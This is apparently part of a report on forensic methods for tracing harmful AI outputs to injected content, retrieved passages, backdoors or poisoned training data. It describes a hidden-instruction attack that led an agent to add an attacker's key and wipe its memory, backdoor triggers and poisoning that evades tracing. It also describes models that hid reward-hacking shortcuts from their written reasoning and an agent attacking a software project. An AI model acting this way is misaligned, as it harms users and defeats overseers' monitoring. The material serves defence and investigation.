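An agent can carry out one hidden instruction over several steps, mixed in with its proper work. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to download a program and upload it to GitHub. The download page contains a hidden instruction, and the agent registers an attacker's login key, finishes the upload and clears its own memory. An investigator who starts from the cleared memory might trace it to the web page and still miss the login key, which is more urgent because the attacker can keep using it.

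AgentTracer uses the agent's written reasoning to link each tool call to the information that prompted it. It then compares every call with the action, target and any conditions the user authorised. It follows the unauthorised steps back from the suspicious call until it reaches outside content.

Yao and colleagues hid 600 successful attacks among 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. AgentTracer found the exact log line where the malicious instruction entered in 94% of cases. In a smaller comparison on 100 attacks, the best competing method found the line in 76% of cases, and a general coding agent that simply read the logs found it in 70%.

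The method depends on the agent's recorded reasoning, which may not describe its real reasons. When Yao and colleagues linked the calls only by their order in time, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. Every incident they traced was an attack. They found that 3.5% of steps in harmless logs were wrongly flagged, but did not measure how often the full procedure would attribute an agent's own mistake to a web page.

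### Removing the suspect and replaying

Attribution narrows the search, and an experiment can then test the suspect. The investigator removes the suspect passage, replays the request many times and compares how often the bad answer appears. Suppose she runs the microwave question 200 times each way:

| Version | Dangerous answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original context | 34 of 200 | 17% |
| Suspect passage removed | 2 of 200 | 1% |

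The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the rate had been only 2%, 200 runs might have given four dangerous answers with the passage and none without it. A passage with no effect would produce a split that uneven about one time in sixteen, so she would need more runs.

Removing a passage also shortens the prompt and moves everything after it, which can change the answer. To control for this, the investigator can replace the suspected passage with a harmless one of the same length and, in separate runs, remove a passage that is not under suspicion. If the suspected passage is the cause, the dangerous answers should disappear only when it is gone. If removing one passage changes nothing, the investigator should remove together all the passages that make the same claim. If the answer persists with every passage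 removed, it comes from the question, the instructions or the weights. Influence functions and other training-data methods can then help investigate the weights.

*AgentSentry* (2026), a live defence for agents, replays the agent's decision with the retrieved text either original or cleaned, and with the user's request either original or masked. If the agent still proposes the transfer when the request is masked, the proposal comes from the retrieved text.

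Long tasks need more care because two runs of an agent can diverge for reasons unrelated to the input being tested. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps all earlier steps fixed, changes only what the model sees at the decision in question, and compares repeated samples of that decision. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) also freezes the earlier context and the agent's memory before resampling.

A test of one decision can miss a passage that causes harm later. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) ran a search agent on 1,000 questions. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the search. One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first useful document didn't mention parties, but it contained the name Linda Lingle, which the agent needed for its next search.

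Across 23,322 such deletions, 36% of the documents had helped the agent even though they didn't help a model answer the question directly. That share may be too high, because the researchers counted any net benefit, however small, and they acknowledge that a model's output can vary between runs even with random sampling switched off. Even so, an investigator shouldn't rule out a document as a cause just because it never mentions microwaves.

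Even a clear result from replay needs interpretation. If removing the passage prevents the dangerous answer, then the answer depended on the passage. Removing the customer's question would also prevent it, though the customer did nothing wrong by asking. Replay can't show whether the passage was malicious, out of date or misread by the model, but the document's edit history may.

### SHAP in a network investigation

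Much of the work on explainable AI in forensics is about AI that investigators use as a tool. For example, *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, July 2026) describes a system that labels network connections as harmless or malicious and uses SHAP to explain each label.

Real network traffic contains private information, and investigators are reluctant to process original evidence. Vela and Pellicer therefore leave the original data untouched and train a generator on a copy to produce artificial traffic with similar statistics. They then train the detector, a set of 100 decision trees, on the artificial traffic.

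Their main dataset, CICIDS2017, has about 2.8 million records of connections, including password guessing, port scans and floods of traffic meant to overload a server. They tested on real traffic every time and reported an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector:

| Test data | Features | Trained on real traffic | Trained on synthetic traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
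| CICIDS2017 | 78 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 45 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Kitsune | 7 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

Training the detector on synthetic data worked on one of three datasets. On UNSW-NB15 the detector caught only a fifth of the attacks, and on Kitsune it flagged nearly all the harmless traffic too. Vela and Pellicer attribute the failures to the number of features and recommend the method for data with at least 30. Their own result for UNSW-NB15, which has 45 features, contradicts that rule. They also say they used CTGAN to generate the data, but explain the failures by the limits of a different generator, the Gaussian copula. Anyone repeating the work would need to know which one they used.

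The claim that synthetic data protects privacy is also weak. It relies on a test showing that the synthetic and real values have different overall distributions, but the synthetic data could still contain copies of individual real records.

The SHAP results look reasonable. The most influential features included connection length, bytes and packets per second, and destination port, all of which a network analyst would check anyway. Vela and Pellicer say the explanations were consistent between real and synthetic traffic but give no figures for this. No practising examiner has yet tried the system.

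They also warn that SHAP values are not evidence of causes or of anyone's intentions, but their sample wording for a report goes beyond what that warning allows. It describes a long connection with a high volume of data as "consistent with exfiltrating behavior", meaning data theft. A nightly backup is also a long connection that moves a lot of data. SHAP can show that the detector reacted to the volume, but the analyst has to find out what the connection carried.

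### An alarm and a harm

When SHAP explains a detector's alarm, the incident happened in the network rather than in the detector, so the analyst can check the alarm against packets, login records and the affected machines. If the explanation is wrong, she loses some time but still has that evidence.

When the AI system itself caused the harm, its output is the incident. No intruder left evidence that could confirm an explanation of the microwave advice, so the investigator has to test the explanation on the system, with the same weights and context. A wrong explanation could lead the company to correct a manual that wasn't at fault and leave the real cause in place.

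The bank's fraud model can belong to either case. If an analyst investigates the payment after seeing the score of 0.90, SHAP helps her decide where to look. If the bank's software blocks the account automatically and the customer can't pay her rent, the score has caused harm. The investigator then has to explain the whole decision, including who set the threshold for blocking and whether the bank should have counted a new phone against the customer. SHAP can divide the 0.90 among the model's inputs, but the investigator has to find the threshold in the bank's settings.

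## Tracing behaviour to training data or altered weights

If the assistant still recommends the metal tray after the investigator has removed every retrieved passage, and neither the question nor the instructions seem to be the cause, the fault may be in the model. Someone may have altered its weights, its training data may have contained bad examples, or it may have generalised wrongly from good ones.

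The investigator should begin with the checks that take minutes and leave the training data until last. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that she may have the weights without the training data, so it matters what each method needs:

| Order | Method | Weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the deployed hash with the signed release | Yes | No |
| 2 | Compare the model with a known good version | Yes, both versions | No |
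| 3 | Look for a trigger in the prompt | No, if she can still run the model | No |
| 3 | Probe the model's internal activations | Yes | No |
| 4 | Search the training text for matches | No | Yes |
| 4 | Estimate the influence of training examples | Yes | Yes, or gradients saved from it |
| 5 | Retrain without the suspect examples | Starting weights | Yes |

### Comparing files and versions

The investigator first compares the hashes of the files the server loaded with those in the signed manifest. If they differ, the investigator should find out who changed the files before examining the training data. If they match, any fault in the weights was already there when the company signed them.

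She then needs a known good version, such as the previous release. Staeves and colleagues also list the base model and the training checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) as evidence of what training changed. Subtracting the good version's weights from the deployed model's shows where they differ. An edit confined to one layer would stand out, whereas full fine-tuning usually shifts most of the weights slightly. With LoRA, the adapter already contains the whole difference. If the deployed model is quantized, she should quantize the good version in the same way, or rounding will produce differences everywhere.

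The size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect, so she also has to run the microwave question on both versions. If the bad advice disappears when she removes the adapter, the fault probably came from fine-tuning. She can then use checkpoints to narrow down when it appeared. With 64 checkpoints, she can find the point in six rounds by testing the middle one and discarding half the range each time. This works only if the behaviour persists once it has appeared. If the company recorded the order of the training examples, she can start with those the model saw just before the change, although earlier examples may have contributed.

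### Finding a trigger

An investigator looking for the input that triggers a backdoor has an advantage over someone testing a model before release, because she already has a prompt that produced the bad answer. She can cut out parts of the prompt and rerun it, keeping only the wording that the behaviour needs. Suppose this leaves a product code, MX-40. She can then ask 200 ordinary questions about metal trays with and without the code, on both releases. These results are invented:

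| Dangerous answers | With MX-40 | Without MX-40 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect release | 171 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| Previous release | 3 of 200 | 2 of 200 |

The code triggers the behaviour only in the suspect release, so the cause is something that changed between the two releases. The change need not be an attack, since a misprinted MX-40 manual in the new training data could produce the same table.

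Searching for an unknown trigger is harder. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes a scanner, developed by Microsoft researchers, that needs the model's weights but not its training data. Language models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner first prompts the model to reproduce some of its training text. It then tests fragments of that text as possible triggers, looking for unusual attention patterns and outputs. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code is harder to find, so a clean scan does not prove that a model has no backdoor.

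### Probing the activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations (its intermediate calculations), such as whether the model is about to give dangerous advice. The investigator records the activations for prompts that do and do not produce the behaviour, trains the probe on some of these activations and tests it on the rest.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and co-workers at Anthropic used probes to detect backdoors in language models. They trained the probes on yes and no answers to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Given one prompt that would set off the backdoor and one that would not, the best probes correctly told them apart more than 99% of the time. The researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and a fault that arose by accident may leave a weaker signal.

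Investigators can also compare two versions of a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran unrelated text through models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The differences in activations revealed the subject. When the researchers amplified those differences, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data, so the method did not require access to that data. The traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, and an attacker could hide them this way.

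A successful probe shows that the activations contain a signal related to the behaviour, but the model may not use it. To check, the investigator can alter that part of the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Searching the training text

If the investigator has the training data, a text search is the natural place to start. The appliance assistant's fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand conversations, which she can search for "metal tray" in seconds.

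Searching everything a large model learned from takes a special index. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built one for OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish their training data. For the largest model, this comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the software can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It works in four steps:

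1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, which are usually long or contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how many words they share with the whole question and answer, giving rare words more weight.

The main steps averaged 4.5 seconds across 98 test conversations. The results can show where a phrase may have come from, but Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output. The model may have learned the same claim from many other pages or put together a common phrase by itself.

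Word-for-word matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke up the matches, and the true source no longer ranked first.

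### Influence functions

Influence functions address a different question: how would the output change if a particular example had carried more or less weight in training? Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them from statistics to deep learning in 2017. Their formula is:

influence = −∇L(test) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(train)

- **L** is the loss, which is low when the model considers an output likely.
- **∇L(train)** is the gradient for the training example. It measures how the loss on that example changes as each weight changes.
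- **H**, the Hessian, describes how the average loss over all the training data curves around the final weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's pull into an estimate of how far the weights move. They move less where the curve is steep, because the other examples hold them in place.
- **∇L(test)** is the gradient for the output under investigation. It converts the movement of the weights into a change in the loss on that output.
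- **The minus sign** is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which is the cooking time it predicts for every meal. It has learned from 100 meals that took an average of 3 minutes, so it predicts 3. The loss is half the squared error, so H is 1. The investigator wants to know whether one 6-minute example pushes the model towards answering 4 minutes. The training gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 and the test gradient is 3 − 4 = −1, so the influence is −(−1) × 1 × (−3) = −3.

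The negative result means that more weight on this example would lower the loss on the 4-minute answer, making that answer more likely. Removing it from the 100 examples reverses the effect and divides it by 100, so the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.030. After retraining on the other 99 meals, the model predicts 2.97 minutes and the loss rises by 0.031.

Some researchers, including Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) in *Under the Influence*, leave out the minus sign because they calculate the effect of removing an example instead of adding weight to it. An investigator has to check which version her software uses, or she may blame an example that made the bad answer less likely.

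#### Approximating the Hessian

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take nearly 200 million terabytes, and the inverse would still have to be computed. Practical methods therefore compress the gradients, treat each layer separately and estimate the Hessian from the gradients. The simplest method leaves out the Hessian and measures how similar the two gradients are. It was the least accurate of the three methods that Sindlinger and colleagues compared.

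*LoRIF* (Li, Le et al., 2026) reduced the storage further by keeping a short summary of each gradient. For a 7-billion-parameter model, an earlier method needed 1.8 TB and 13 minutes to process 1,000 outputs, while LoRIF needed 87 GB and 36 seconds, with slightly lower quality. A larger version handled a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million training examples with 1.4 TB and 14 minutes. These figures exclude the initial pass to compute the gradients and cover only fine-tuning data. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on the trillions of tokens used to train a base model.

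### How well the estimates match retraining

Li and colleagues tested their estimates by removing examples from a set of 1,024 and retraining GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. They removed 50 examples one at a time and repeated each version with 50 random starting points, for 2,550 training runs in total. The correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.40, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking and 0 no relationship.

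Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, got much better results by working backwards through the whole training run instead of relying on the final weights. They predicted the loss that would result from removing random sets containing 1% of the training data. The correlation between the predicted losses and the actual losses after retraining was 0.96 for a small image model and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned. Earlier methods had a correlation of 0.25 on the image model and were no better than guessing on Gemma.

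For each output, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the original training, which is reasonable for one serious incident. The training run must be exactly repeatable, so the company must have kept the starting weights, the random seeds and the order of the data. Some training procedures also need changes before the method works. Its accuracy falls as the share of training data removed grows, and a group of poisoned examples may have a larger effect than a random group of the same size.

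#### What the top-ranked examples contain

Sindlinger and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring examples contain what an investigator is looking for. They trained pairs of small language models, one with and one without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. This showed which behaviours depended on those sentences. They then looked at the ten highest-scoring examples for each behaviour.

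Up to 86% of those ten examples contained the easiest pattern, found in sentences such as "There are few cars". For reflexives such as "himself", the best method reached only 30%, while an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, no method exceeded 35%. For the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top-ranked examples mentioned only one of a fact's two parts, such as Paris but not France. Such examples may well have influenced the model, but a court might not find them convincing. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken estimates could lead to "unwarranted blame".

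Text that looks relevant to an output can also have little effect on it. Li and colleagues compared LoRIF with a search for examples that the model represents in a similar way. They gave the model one more training step on the examples each method found, to see whether the original output became more likely. The similarity search found text that looked almost as relevant as LoRIF's but had about a seventh of the effect.

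In one case, LoRIF linked many answers on sensitive subjects to a training conversation on a different subject, in which the assistant added a disclaimer and then complied with a request for a hateful monologue. The similarity search did not find this conversation. Li and colleagues think the model may have learned to add a disclaimer and then comply, and suggest replacing such examples and retesting the model.

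### Tracing a group of poisoned examples

A poisoning attack usually needs many examples, each with a small effect. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, therefore searched for groups of examples. Their method starts with one wrong output, the model and all its training data:

1. For each training example, calculate how the last layer's weights would change if the model forgot it.
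2. Sort the examples into two groups according to those changes.
3. Make the model "unlearn" one group. This means training it briefly to give every label the same probability on that group, while keeping its normal answers on the rest.
4. Run the attack input again. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the group is innocent and the software discards it.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when it can discard no more.

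Shan and colleagues tested the method on image and malware classifiers with six kinds of attack. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The search took between two minutes and three and a half hours. On the simplest attack, influence functions scored below 69% on both measures. On a larger image dataset, the influence calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards.

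Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, found attacks that evade this kind of search. Unlearning a group only approximates training without it, and an attacker can exploit the difference. Their own method, for models trained on several organisations' data, compares the gradient for the wrong output with those for each organisation's examples at several points in training. It averages only the highest similarities, because an average over everything would hide a few poisoned examples among thousands of clean ones. The model's owner has to save compressed gradients during training but does not need to keep the data. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, extended poisoning traceback to models that many devices train together without pooling their data.

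Gradients of a language model's weights can be unreliable for tracing its behaviour to training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test on three models, using 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of which contained a backdoor. Methods based on weight gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike. A method that uses gradients of the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. However, this method still needs the fine-tuning data, and the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves.

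### Retraining without the suspects

An opposing expert could argue that influence estimates are too unreliable to be evidence. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found them fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in deep ones. The results also varied with the training settings and the test case chosen. Methods have improved since then, but a correlation of 0.40 is still too weak a basis for accusing a data supplier.

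To avoid relying on the estimates, the investigator can use them only to choose suspect training examples, then retrain the model without those examples and report the result. *Delta-Influence* (2024) takes this approach. Its method can start from a single affected output, and retraining without the examples it identified removed several kinds of poisoning.

Suppose fine-tuning the assistant takes six hours on a graphics processor that costs $3 an hour, or $18 a run. She could train ten models on all the data, ten without the suspect examples and ten without an equal number chosen at random, for a total of $540. The random removals show whether any dataset of that smaller size would have had the same effect. Removing each of 5,000 examples separately would cost $90,000 even with one run each, so she needs the estimates to narrow the search.

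An investigator who retrains a model with and without the suspect data needs several runs of each kind, because repeated training runs produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should therefore predict the whole range of outcomes across runs. If the full dataset produces the dangerous behaviour in only half the runs, one harmless model trained without the suspect data could easily be luck. If removing the data had no effect, five harmless models out of five would occur about 3% of the time.

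If the behaviour persists after the suspect examples are removed, they may still have contributed to it. Schoepf (2024) notes in *Potion* that undiscovered poison left in the data can bring the trigger back even after full retraining. Rose and colleagues prove a related result for an idealised model that can fit the clean and poisoned data equally well. If two suppliers provide the same poison, removing only one supplier's data does not change the behaviour. The investigator should therefore also add each supplier's suspect examples separately to data she trusts. If each set produces the behaviour by itself, both suppliers provided enough poison to cause it.

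Ordinary facts can be just as hard to remove. The Wikipedia model that Sindlinger and colleagues trained had learned roughly 660 of the facts they tested. They then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a new model. The new model failed to learn 261 of those facts but still got most of the others right. The search may have missed some sentences, and a model can sometimes guess a fact from related ones.

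Retraining a large base model costs too much for most investigations. Li and colleagues' test of one extra training step is affordable, but it shows only that an example can push the finished model towards the bad answer, not that it did so during the original training. If the appliance company traces the fault to its base model, it may have to rely on the model's developer to find the cause and switch to another model in the meantime.

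## Testing explanations before reporting them

By this stage the investigator may suspect that a passage in a manual, a trigger in the prompt or a group of training examples caused the incident. If she used an explanation method to identify it, she also has to test the method, because most of these methods rank one candidate first even when none of them is the cause.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model computed. It is stable if it stays much the same when an investigator changes something that shouldn't matter, such as a random seed. Stability is easier to check, but a biased method can make the same mistake every time.

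| Test | Sign of failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat with new random seeds | The top-ranked feature changes, or its contribution switches between positive and negative | The method may be consistently wrong |
| Change the baseline | An equally reasonable baseline leads to a different conclusion | Nobody may have tried the most suitable baseline |
| Compare methods | They name different features, or overlap no more than chance would produce | The methods may share a false assumption |
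| Delete the supposedly decisive feature | The output changes no more than after deleting a random feature | The shortened input may be unrealistic |
| Randomise the model's weights | The explanation barely changes | The explanation depends on the weights but may still be wrong |
| Try cases with a known cause | The method misses planted causes, or names a cause where there is none | Real faults may be harder to find |

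The investigator should run the last test first, because it can rule out a method before anyone applies it to the incident. She should also write down what counts as a pass before she sees any results. Otherwise she may be tempted to keep trying baselines until the suspect ranks first.

### Seeds and baselines

LIME and most versions of SHAP work from a random sample of altered inputs, so their scores vary from run to run. Suppose 20 runs give passage 12 of a microwave manual an average score of 0.41, with a typical variation of 0.03. Passages 4 and 7 average 0.12 and 0.10, each varying by 0.05. Passage 12 clearly ranks first, but the order of the other two in any single run is mostly chance. Using four times as many altered inputs per run would halve their variation to 0.025, which is still more than the 0.02 gap between their averages.

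SHAP's exact calculation for decision trees involves no sampling, so it passes this test automatically. It still needs the baseline test, because the new phone's share in the fraud example depended on the comparison case. The report should name that case, as in "compared with a payment to a familiar recipient from a familiar phone, the new phone added 0.30". If the conclusion holds only for one baseline, the investigator has to explain why that baseline is the right one.

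### When methods disagree

In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and co-workers compared popular explanation methods and found that they often differed on which features mattered most, how those features ranked, and the direction of their effects. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such conflicts at work. Many had no principled way to resolve them and used the method they preferred.

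One simple way to measure agreement between two methods is to count the features their top-five lists share. Chance alone would give an average overlap of 5 × 5 ÷ n, where n is the number of features. An overlap of three is therefore strong agreement for a network detector with 78 features, where the chance average is 0.3, but almost no evidence of agreement for ten retrieved passages, where it is 2.5.

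Two methods can disagree even when neither is faulty. For instance, when passages repeat each other, removing one can give a different result from testing it alone. The investigator should work out whether such a cause explains the difference. If she can't, she should report both results.

Agreement between explanation methods can also mislead. In 2020, Dylan Slack and co-workers built models to deceive LIME and SHAP, which both learn about a model by feeding it altered inputs. Many of these inputs look unlike any real case, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise them and send them to a harmless model. Real applicants went to a model that discriminated by race or another sensitive feature. The explanations then often described the harmless model. Later versions of both methods can use more realistic inputs, which makes this trick harder but doesn't rule it out.

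This matters most when the company under investigation supplies the model and would benefit from a favourable explanation. The investigator should confirm the hashes of the whole release, including any code that routes requests, and look for a second model. She can also avoid artificial inputs by comparing the logged decisions for pairs of real customers who differ in little except the suspect feature. If those decisions suggest that the feature matters but LIME and SHAP both give it no weight, she should rely on the decisions.

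### Deletion and random weights

To run the deletion test on a prompt, the investigator removes the suspect passage and replays the rest. For a fraud score, the investigator replaces the feature named in the explanation with its baseline value, then compares the drop in the score with the drop after replacing other, randomly chosen features.

The drop in score from resetting a feature need not match the feature's Shapley value. In the fraud example, resetting the new recipient lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20, and resetting the new phone lowers it to 0.40. Those drops of 0.70 and 0.50 add up to 1.20, although the two features together raised the score by only 0.80. The sum is larger because part of the increase occurs only when both features are present, and each reset removes that part. An opposing expert might present the mismatch as an error, so the report should explain it.

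The deletion test also favours methods that work by deletion. If LIME identifies a feature because removing it changed the output, removing it again provides little independent confirmation. A better check is to replace the feature with several realistic values and see whether the output changes with it.

The test with random weights comes from a 2018 paper on image classifiers by Julius Adebayo and co-workers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned, and computed the explanations again. Some popular methods still highlighted nearly the same outlines. These pictures looked like sensible explanations, but they showed the edges of objects in the photograph rather than anything the network had learned.

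An investigator can run the same test on the appliance assistant by ranking the passages behind the saved answer twice, first with the model's real weights and then with random ones. The two rankings should have little in common. If they are nearly the same, the method is probably responding to something in the text, such as a passage's length or its position in the prompt. A model made of decision trees has no weights to randomise, so she would shuffle its training labels and retrain it. She can't do either with a model she rents through an online interface, so the report should list the test as not done.

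### Cases with a known cause

To measure how often a method is wrong, the investigator needs cases whose cause she already knows. She could plant a false passage in 60 ordinary requests, confirm by replay that it causes the bad answer, and count how often the method identifies it. She also needs 60 requests whose mistakes have nothing to do with the retrieved text. She has to set a minimum score before the test and treat anything below it as "no cause found".

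A small test is weak evidence even if the method makes no mistakes. After 20 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), and after 60 it could be as high as 5%. The extra cases take little time, since AttnTrace would finish all 120 in under an hour and a half even at the slowest speed in its tests on inserted instructions.

Planted passages are usually more obvious than real faults, so the measured error rate is probably too low for subtle faults. The investigator can make the test harder by using misprints and out-of-date instructions from the company's manuals.

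### Whether explanations help people find faults

A faithful explanation is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it, and the evidence suggests they often don't. In a 2020 study by Adebayo and co-workers, participants saw image classifiers, some of them defective, with explanations of their outputs. They mostly failed to identify the defective ones from the explanations and relied on whether the predicted labels looked right. A 2022 follow-up tested models that had learned a false clue, such as a mark in the corner of the image. The explanations helped little unless the person already suspected that clue.

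In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. This is good evidence for giving investigators that access, but weak evidence that explanation methods help, because the successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model.

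Vela and Pellicer propose a more direct test for their network detector, in which examiners would write reports on controlled incidents with and without SHAP. Nobody has run it yet. A company could try a small version by planting ten faults in a test system and giving explanations to only half of its engineers. A few of these explanations should be wrong, to see whether the engineers notice.

### A model's written reasoning

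Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Investigators should treat a logged sentence such as "The manual says this tray is safe in all our ovens" as a witness's testimony. It may be accurate, and it suggests where to look, but someone has to check it before the investigation closes.

Experiments have shown for several years that a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about a quarter of them.

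Training can make these omissions more frequent. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means getting a good score without doing the task properly, such as by exploiting a weakness in the grading. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

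*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage of Google's safety report in which the reasoning's use of terms related to such shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the wording would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The first run was small and did not produce a released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

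On these figures, an investigator who searched the reasoning for signs of a shortcut would have missed about one in nine shortcuts at the start of training and more than one in three at the end. She should therefore ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the written reasoning. If it did, or if the developer won't answer, she can't treat a reason's absence from the text as evidence that it played no part.

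Some models are also better than others at controlling what they write in their reasoning when instructed to. According to Cheng, as of October 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and nobody knew it had this ability when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

Each statement in the reasoning can be checked separately. To check the sentence about the tray, the investigator would:

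1. Look in the log for the passage it refers to. If no retrieved manual mentions the tray, the statement is false.
2. Remove the passage and replay the request. If the dangerous answer is just as common, the passage was not the reason.
3. Keep the passage but change the sentence in the reasoning to its opposite, and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that sentence.

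The investigator also has to judge whether the stated reason would justify the action even if it were sincere, since the UK AI Security Institute found invalid justifications when it investigated an agent's attack on a software project. An explanation the model gives afterwards, when asked why it gave an answer, is even weaker evidence, because it is a new text that may have nothing to do with the original computation. There is also no formal or de facto standard for evaluating systems that explain themselves, according to a review of 105 studies by Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*.

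### Is SHAP ready for forensic use?

Vela and Pellicer require a forensic explanation to reflect how the model behaves, give the same result for the same input, and make sense to investigators, lawyers and judges without training in machine learning. They state that SHAP meets all three requirements, which is hard to reconcile with the objection from Staeves and colleagues that nobody has evaluated explanation methods for forensic use. Staeves and colleagues add that most methods need valid input data, which an investigator may not have, and that results with unknown uncertainty are hard to defend in court.

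The claim for SHAP rests mostly on theory. For example, its formula guarantees that a feature's share won't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Vela and Pellicer's evidence on stability is a table that rates SHAP "High", with no measurements to support the rating. The second requirement is still the easiest to accept for decision trees, but not for language models, for which SHAP has to sample.

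Their case studies cast doubt on the third requirement. They describe password-guessing attacks as large numbers of short connections and port scans as extremely short ones. Yet in their guide to interpreting SHAP results, they write that when connection length is influential in these two attacks, it indicates "persistent connections". SHAP had identified a feature that mattered, but the written interpretation got its meaning backwards. If the people who designed the system can make this mistake, so can a lawyer reading the chart. A report should always give the feature's value next to its contribution.

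Staeves and colleagues have the stronger argument for now, but a company can answer some of their objections in a particular case. If it saved the full prompt, it has the valid input, and tests on known cases give the missing error rate for that system.

### Expert evidence and proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. The tests above provide much of the support needed to meet these requirements. The saved prompt and weights are the data, the known cases show how reliable the method is, and the repeated runs, baselines and deletions show how well it worked on this incident.

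Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party submits an AI system's output without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". The committee, which proposes changes to the federal rules, drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. It would apply Rule 702's standards to such output.

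Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reported that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Most commentators thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether an expert should always be necessary. On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to send it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Ontario is moving faster. Its Civil Rules Committee has been drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November,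 according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

The revised US draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying note lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether the input and training data suit the case
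- whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances
- which records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators have tested the system
- whether the other side has received enough information about how it works

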